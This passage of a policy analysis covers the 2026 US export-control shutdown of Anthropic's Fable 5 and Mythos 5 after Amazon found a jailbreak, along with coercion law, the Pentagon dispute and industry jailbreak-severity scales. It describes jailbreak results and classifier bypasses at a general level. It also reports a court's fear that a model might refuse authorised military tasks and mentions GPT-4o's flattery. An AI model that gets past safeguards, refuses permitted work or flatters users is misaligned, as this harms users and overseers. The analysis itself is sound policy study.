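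Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week too. Its researchers found a narrower jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke with him that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House had the NSA check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could get around the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

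On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, but it kept them online. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a directive from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. on 12 June (13 June in Europe) it had shut off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, described this as the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial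 AI model in wide public use.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to take the models down before it issued the order, but they disagree about almost everything else. The administration's account comes from officials who spoke to Axios and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), and from a post by White House adviser David Sacks that Tom's Hardware summarised. Anthropic's account comes from its public statements and from people close to the company.

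| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Officials had said that this release would be the first test of the new executive order | Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objected |
| Requests on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to act | A call at 1 p.m. set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
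| Anthropic's answer | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| The jailbreak | It opened up the more advanced model's full hacking abilities | It exposed a few minor flaws that were already known |

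Both versions of Anthropic's answer may be partly true. Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic objected publicly to recalling a product over such a finding. The company could have been willing to repair the safeguard but not to withdraw the model in the meantime, which an official who wanted immediate action might well call a refusal. Anthropic could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier before the 90-minute deadline, so "fix or remove" in practice meant removing the model.

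Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report, though Anthropic showed it to her. The administration has not published its own analysis, but the NSA's reported check suggests that officials did not simply take Amazon's word.

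The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

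Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. If the Post's account is right, some officials already wanted the order, and the jailbreak gave them an opportunity to get it. In that case, quickly patching the jailbreak might not have prevented the order.

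### A formal order with unwritten conditions

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day a delegation met Commerce Department officials, including researchers from CAISI, the department's AI testing body. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Amodei and President Trump sat at the same G7 round table on Wednesday, and on Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and create a framework for judging future jailbreaks.

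On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, since they could vet a list of partners but not the public. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

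It was never clear what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. Sacks said the administration would lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own "national security apparatus is hardened", according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could patch the jailbreak, but it did not control the government's defences, and no developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

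The withdrawal is a borderline case of informal pressure. An informal request on Friday afternoon failed, and a formal directive then led to the shutdown within hours. The directive required the government's permission but set no safety standard that Anthropic could meet, so the company and officials settled the terms of that permission in private. The new classifier and the promises came from this bargaining, in which the government used the formal order as leverage. The classifier counts as a stated cause on the attribution scale because Anthropic said it built the classifier in response to Amazon's report and with the government's help.

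Anthropic probably underestimated the risk of saying no. In the earlier cost comparison, it would have put *Δp*, the added chance of formal action, fairly low, because by its account nobody had objected to the launch, and no government had used export controls this way before. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic obeyed it at once.

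Transformer argued that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this was the worst form of it, because it came after release and rested on no agreed threshold. If the administration believed the public already had access to a dangerous ability, it could answer that it had no time to write criteria. That would defend the speed of the order, but it is a poor defence of keeping the conditions unpublished for the next 18 days, when officials were negotiating them anyway.

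### How the safety margin works

To judge the patch, it helps to know what Fable's classifiers were trying to block. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

- *Prohibited use* helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a water supply.
- *High-risk dual use* is normal work for security professionals but looks the same as an attack. A penetration tester, for instance, breaks into a client's systems with permission.
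- *Low-risk dual use* mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- *Benign use* includes debugging and repairing known flaws.

The classifiers are meant to block the two riskier groups and allow benign use. No classifier can sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets them to block many low-risk requests in order to let fewer harmful ones through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

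As a hypothetical example, suppose users send 10,000 requests about software, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier might stop 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly block 100 harmless ones. A wide margin might let through only one harmful request instead of ten, but wrongly block 900 harmless ones instead of 100.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets only requests inside the margin past the classifier, and those were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classed every Fable jailbreak reported by then as minor, including Amazon's. By this account the margin worked as intended, since Amazon's researchers got past the classifier only for routine defensive work.

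### What the patch achieved

Amazon's technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

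This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon's researchers may have tried it on easy code. On harder code, it might have led Fable to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. Outsiders could check this by using the technique on software with known but very difficult flaws and comparing Fable's results with those of weaker models. Anthropic has published no such test.

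The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. But other models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, so the patch may do little to limit what users can learn about the examples in Amazon's report. It protects people mainly if the technique could also have been used to find harder flaws, which Opus would probably miss.

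Ordinary programmers bore the inconvenience. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which it never meant to block. It did not say how common these false positives would be, so outsiders cannot tell how much inconvenience came with the 99% figure.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI seems not to have published its own assessment, so its reasons and any reservations are unknown. If Anthropic's account is fair, the assessment is awkward for the administration, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the restriction.

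An outside test four weeks after Fable's return also favoured Anthropic. FAR.AI, an AI safety research firm, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The result shows that the government had intervened against one of the better-protected models, though not whether the patch made a difference, because FAR.AI tested only the repaired Fable. But one official told Axios that no rival model had reached the level of ability that made Mythos a threat, and an attacker gains less by breaking the safeguards of a less capable model.

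#### Whether Anthropic loosened the classifier later

Anthropic promised to refine the new classifier and reduce its false positives. It has apparently not announced any loosening of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier since then, though it may have made adjustments without announcing them.

The 7 August update was to a separate classifier, for biology. Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, Fable then passed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. People could ask about lab results or symptoms with fewer interruptions, but the classifier still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unusable for professional drug development. The June order was about hacking, and nothing connects it with this change. But the update shows that Anthropic announces large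 reductions in false positives when it achieves them, so its silence about the cybersecurity classifier is stronger evidence that there was no similar reduction there.

### The severity scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about a word. Officials heard "jailbreak" and saw an emergency, whereas Anthropic saw a trivial bypass, and the industry had no agreed way to tell the two apart. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on 3 July. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

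| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

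The sum of the scores gives a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would now score CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

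By that logic, Amazon's technique would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right. Anthropic has just lost its best product over this jailbreak, so it has an obvious interest in a scale that rates the jailbreak at zero. The rule is still sensible, since blocking one route to something freely available elsewhere does little good. But as poorly protected models become more capable, a jailbreak of a well-protected model scores lower, even though attackers have become more dangerous.

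The draft also does not say at which level a company should withdraw a model or a government should make it do so, the question that caused the trouble in June. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start introducing preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not promise to take the model down.

No government or developer is known to have formally adopted the scale, but five months after the dispute it had grown from one company's draft into an industry proposal. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope and ease of deployment* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with criteria that closely resemble Anthropic's. Ferreira compared the proposal to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. The Forum's six members include OpenAI and Meta,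 neither of which Anthropic had named as a partner in the first draft.

### The four commitments to government

Anthropic made its promises on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls:

1. *Early access.* Government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, if the model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security.
2. *Rapid information sharing.* Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test its new safeguards.
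3. *Joint research.* It will set up dedicated teams and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
4. *A common standard.* It will work with officials and other companies on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Much of this was already happening. Anthropic described the commitments as building on nearly two years of testing with the government, and said officials had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Early access had not prevented the crisis in June, because the parties had not agreed on a procedure for handling a jailbreak found after release.

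The promise to share information addresses that gap most directly. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, but the White House heard of it through a remark on a call about something else. If Anthropic had sent officials the finding along with its tests on weaker models, the two sides could at least have started by arguing about the evidence. But the promise covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic considered this one minor. To prevent a repeat, Anthropic would need to report borderline cases too.

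Anthropic specified no deadlines or amount of computing power, so outsiders have little to check the commitments against. Its fourth promise, made in June, was to develop a common standard with the government, but it may have since taken a different approach. In the autumn, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body "without government oversight", which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could produce a common standard, but nobody has publicly linked it to the June promise.

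### What was gained beyond the patch

Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the return of both models mostly put customers back where they were before the order. The most concrete addition was a public programme for reporting jailbreaks. Anyone can report a way to unlock Fable's hacking abilities to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same technique.

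AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the suspension gave Anthropic a strong incentive to set up a credible disclosure process, and calls the programme Anthropic launched markedly more transparent than usual. The link between the suspension and the programme is an inference, but a reasonable one, since Anthropic announced the programme in the same post as Fable 5's return. The programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only cybersecurity. Researchers who find a way to get the model's help with a biological weapon have no equally open channel for reporting it, although that danger is at least as serious.

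The shutdown may also have given the government the time it wanted to strengthen its own defences, but officials have published nothing to show that they used the time that way. Meanwhile, Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or longer, though they could still use Anthropic's older models.

The order also made foreign users less willing to rely on American models. Al Carns, a member of the British Parliament whom Nolan quotes, said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable before the withdrawal. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call" about dependence on other countries' technology. If customers switch to models with weaker safeguards in response, the order could leave them less safe.

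Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. It may also discourage the people who test their models. Amazon reported the flaw to the developer, as a responsible tester should, and within two days the government had forced a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion to withdraw its best product. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". The next investor that finds a jailbreak may choose to tell only the developer.

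## When does a government request become unlawful coercion?

Anthropic obeyed the export directive against Fable 5 without going to court, but it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's earlier attempt to make it change its terms of use. That litigation tests the American constitutional rule that officials may try to persuade a private party to suppress speech but may not coerce it into doing so. The rule protects AI companies less than it seems to, because a request about a model may not concern speech and few of the people affected can get a case before a judge.

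### How courts tell persuasion from a threat

The Supreme Court established the rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from corrupting books. It could not ban books or prosecute anyone, so it sent distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for under-18s. The notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Court held that the notices were unlawful censorship, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from officials. It also objected that publishers got no hearing before the commission listed a book and no review by a judge afterwards.

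In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion, even though the alleged pressure was on insurers rather than the NRA.

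The Court also approved of four questions that lower courts had been asking, though no single answer decides a case:

1. What words and tone did the official use?
2. Did the official have power over the recipient?
3. Did the recipient understand the message as a threat?
4. Did the message mention harmful consequences for refusing?

Senator Blackburn's letter about Gemma looks like persuasion under this test. Her tone was fierce, but she could not punish Google by herself and apparently named no penalty.

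### Who can bring a case

Many claims fail before a court considers any of those questions. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration for urging platforms to remove what it considered misinformation about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone.

In Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. To win an order against future pressure, they had to show that they would probably suffer an injury soon, that the officials would cause it, and that the order would prevent it. But the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun tightening their rules before many of the officials' messages.

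Plaintiffs therefore have to solve the attribution problem described earlier, and timing alone is not enough. Suppose a business had sued over its 13-day wait for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had given its own reasons for a staged release, so the business would have struggled to prove that the White House caused the delay. The wait would also have ended before a judge could hear the case, so the business would have had to show that another delay was likely. OpenAI could have proved its own injury much more easily, but it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials who might have views on its next launch.

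Claims for compensation seldom succeed either. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled out damages suits against federal officials for retaliating against speech. State officials can be liable, but usually only if they break clearly established law, and in 2025 an appeals court ruled for Vullo because the law she was accused of breaking had not been clearly established.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

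The coercion rule helps an AI developer only if officials are trying to suppress speech. A developer can argue that they are, because it uses training and written instructions to decide how a model will handle a contested subject, much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression.

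In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and officials loosened the rules before the court could rule again.

The opposing argument is that a model is mainly a tool. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read a model's weights. The White House worried about Mythos because it could find flaws in software, not because of any opinion it expressed. Another appeals court held in 2001 that the government may restrict what a program does even if its code is also speech. Courts have not settled whether chatbots' answers are speech either. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that they were.

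The answer probably depends on whether officials object to the content of a model's output, such as a chatbot's answers about a president, or to an ability, such as breaking into networks. Companies therefore have their best constitutional defence against pressure over political answers and a much weaker one against pressure to delay a model with dangerous abilities. To resist a delay, they would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or skipped a required procedure.

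### Pressure over political bias

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for records of any contact with the Biden administration about restricting what AI systems could say. A company could guess from the letters which answers would attract more questions from the committee, although the letters concerned past jawboning and did not tell companies how their models should answer. The Constitution largely shields congressional inquiries from lawsuits.

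Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, came closer to a threat that July. Some chatbots, when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, had put Donald Trump last. Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, demanding documents and suggesting that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law. He had the power to investigate and sue under that law. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which courts protect strongly when a person publishes it. Missouri had been the lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where it objected to similar pressure from a Democratic administration.

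Bailey's evidence was also thin, because he relied on answers to a single question. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviews research on social media and search engines, including a study of Google Search in which the political lean of the results depended largely on the query. The political lean of a chatbot's answers could easily depend on the question in the same way. No company seems to have changed its chatbot in response to Bailey's letters, and none sued him over them.

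The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" instead applied pressure through federal contracts, which it tied to ideological neutrality. It also told agencies to make vendors that break its terms pay for removing the model. The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, since it doesn't have to buy a chatbot it considers biased. But using a contract to control what a company says to everyone else raises a constitutional problem, and the Supreme Court restricted this in a 2013 case about conditions on public funding. A developer could avoid the problem by building a separate federal version, but changing one model for all customers may be cheaper.

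Companies did report changes in political behaviour that year, based on their own tests:

- In April, Meta said that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers half as often.
- In October, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions and reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models.
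- In November, Anthropic published a test that pairs requests from opposing political viewpoints and checks whether a model treats them equally. It scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%.

Meta had reported an improvement, but Llama 4 scored low in Anthropic's test, which shows how much these results depend on the method. Only timing links the results to the political pressure, and Meta made its change before both Bailey's letters and the order. Every company with customers across the political spectrum also has a commercial reason to avoid looking partisan. The order may have encouraged companies to publish their tests, since a vendor that has already measured bias can more easily defend itself to a federal buyer.

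### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic was about safeguards written into a contract. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It could not enforce these bans by technical means or directly see how the military used Claude.

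On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. This was about as clear a threat as an official can make, because he had the power, named the penalties and set a deadline.

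Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

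Because Anthropic had refused, the central issue in the cases was retaliation, which means punishing someone for past speech. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

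#### Two courts and two explanations

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | A broader range of manipulation, with no bad motive needed |
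| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond first | Yes, it could respond afterwards |
| What happened to the designation? | The court set it aside | It stayed in force |

Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the official who wrote it told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin thought made little sense if he feared sabotage. She also cited *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech.

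The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's AI safety advocacy was protected but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic cannot alter a model that the military is already using, but the court pointed out that the company trains each new version. Lin answered that concern by saying that the Pentagon tests every version before using it.

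The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit had to review only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a refused contract term explains well. Lin also had to judge whether the government could bar Claude from agencies with no military role and forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. A refused term is a poor explanation for those measures. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked. The government also weakened its case before her by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, a risk that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed.

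Neither ruling is final. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in November.

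If the decision stands, officials will have more leverage in future negotiations. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The label is expensive even when a court suspends it quickly. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, which the company estimated could together cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

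### Should officials be free to apply informal pressure?

The best defence of informal pressure is that criticising companies is part of an elected official's job. Voters whose children use a chatbot may want their senator to complain about it long before Congress passes a law, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Vullo* that officials may criticise forcefully. Informal requests are also easier to reverse, as the Mythos case showed. By contrast, Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court eight months after the formal designation.

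The main objection to private pressure is that officials don't have to give reasons, keep a record or allow an appeal. In the Pentagon case, when the government had to justify its measures to Lin, its whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the first two. The government warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic explained that it had no access to models once the military was using them. If Anthropic had given in to the ultimatum in February, the government would never have had to defend its reasons in court.

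The defence works well for public criticism, which anyone can answer, but badly for a private demand from an official who can punish a refusal. Officials could answer much of the objection by putting such demands in writing, with a reason, the legal power they might use and an expiry date. This would take hours rather than months, and sensitive evidence could go in a classified annex. Officials would lose some deniability, and a company that sued could use the document as evidence.

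## Do the changes last?

Most changes that companies made under pressure did not last in their original form. By December 2026, companies had reversed five of the 15 changes that pressure probably caused and replaced four with narrower measures. They were keeping another five voluntarily, and lawmakers had written a version of the remaining one into law.

These are the four possible outcomes:

- *Reversed.* The company goes back to what it did before, or drops a promise.
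- *Replaced by a narrower measure.* The company restores the product but keeps some new limits or controls.
- *Kept voluntarily.* The change stays in force although no law requires it.
- *Written into law.* Lawmakers turn the change, or something close to it, into a legal duty.

A company can reverse a change without breaking a promise. OpenAI kept its word when it ended GPT-5.6's limited preview, because it had presented the preview as temporary.

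The table covers the main changes for which pressure was graded as a stated or inferred cause. It includes two older changes with longer records: Google's weapons pledge and Amazon's suspension of police facial recognition. Days are counted from the first dated pressure over the issue, or from the company's first response if complaints built up gradually. The table leaves out OpenAI's rules for Sora and its rollback of GPT-4o's flattery because OpenAI has since withdrawn both products.

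| Change | Days from pressure to change | Status in December 2026 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google pledges not to build AI weapons (2018) | 38–67 | Dropped in February 2025 | Reversed | Inferred |
| OpenAI brings back GPT-4o (2025) | 4 | Removed again in February 2026 | Reversed | Stated |
| Google removes Gemma from AI Studio (2025) | 2 | New version there since April 2026 | Reversed | Inferred |
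| Anthropic holds back wider access to Mythos Preview (2026) | Not known | Access widened after five weeks | Reversed | Inferred |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners (2026) | At least 2 | Opened to everyone after 13 days | Reversed | Stated |
| Google postpones Bard in the EU (2023) | Not known | Launched after a month, with more user controls | Narrower measure | Inferred |
| Google pauses Gemini's images of people (2024) | 1 | Restored after six months, with limits | Narrower measure | Inferred |
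| Meta pauses training on Europeans' posts (2024) | Not known | Resumed after 11 months, with an easier way to object | Narrower measure | Stated |
| DeepSeek suspends downloads in South Korea (2025) | 15 | Resumed after ten weeks, with privacy changes | Narrower measure | Stated |
| Amazon suspends police use of its face comparison tool (2020) | About two years | No known end | Kept voluntarily | Inferred |
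| Meta deletes its rule allowing romantic chats with children (2025) | Not known | No known return | Kept voluntarily | Inferred |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors (2025) | 48, from the FTC's order | No known end | Kept voluntarily | Stated |
| Anthropic makes Fable 5's hidden limits visible (2026) | 1 | No known return to hidden limits | Kept voluntarily | Inferred |
| Anthropic adds a cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5 (2026) | 19 | No announced loosening | Kept voluntarily | Stated |
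| X limits Grok's edits of photos of real people (2026) | 12 | EU ban on "nudification" tools since December | Written into law, in the EU | Inferred |

The table probably overstates how many changes will last, because most of the ones companies are still keeping are recent. Apart from Amazon's, the oldest is Meta's deleted rule, at about 16 months. Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, so a table made before 2025 would have listed it as kept.

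### Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement in April 2018, and that dozens resigned in May. On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms". It also let the Maven contract lapse. The principles did not mention the protest but closely matched its subject.

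The pledge ruled out only some military work. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Maven also continued after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is the only evidence linking the removal to the new administration.

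In April 2026 Google went further and agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording did not bind the Pentagon, and one said Google would have to remove safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

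Employees protested again, but their open letter had only about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with roughly 4,000 on the Maven petition. This time, Google did not give way. Layoffs had made staff easier to replace, and after Maven the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organise. Nolan also notes that Google could point to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted similar terms. In 2018 Google's main worry was its own staff, but after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic it also had reason to fear the government's response if it refused.

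Google has not dropped every restraint. It withdrew from a $100 million drone swarm programme, officially for lack of resources, though Tom's Hardware cites internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the Pentagon deal from inside the company, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the removal of an explicit promise. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), but there is no sign that her departure affected them.

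### Amazon's suspension of police facial recognition

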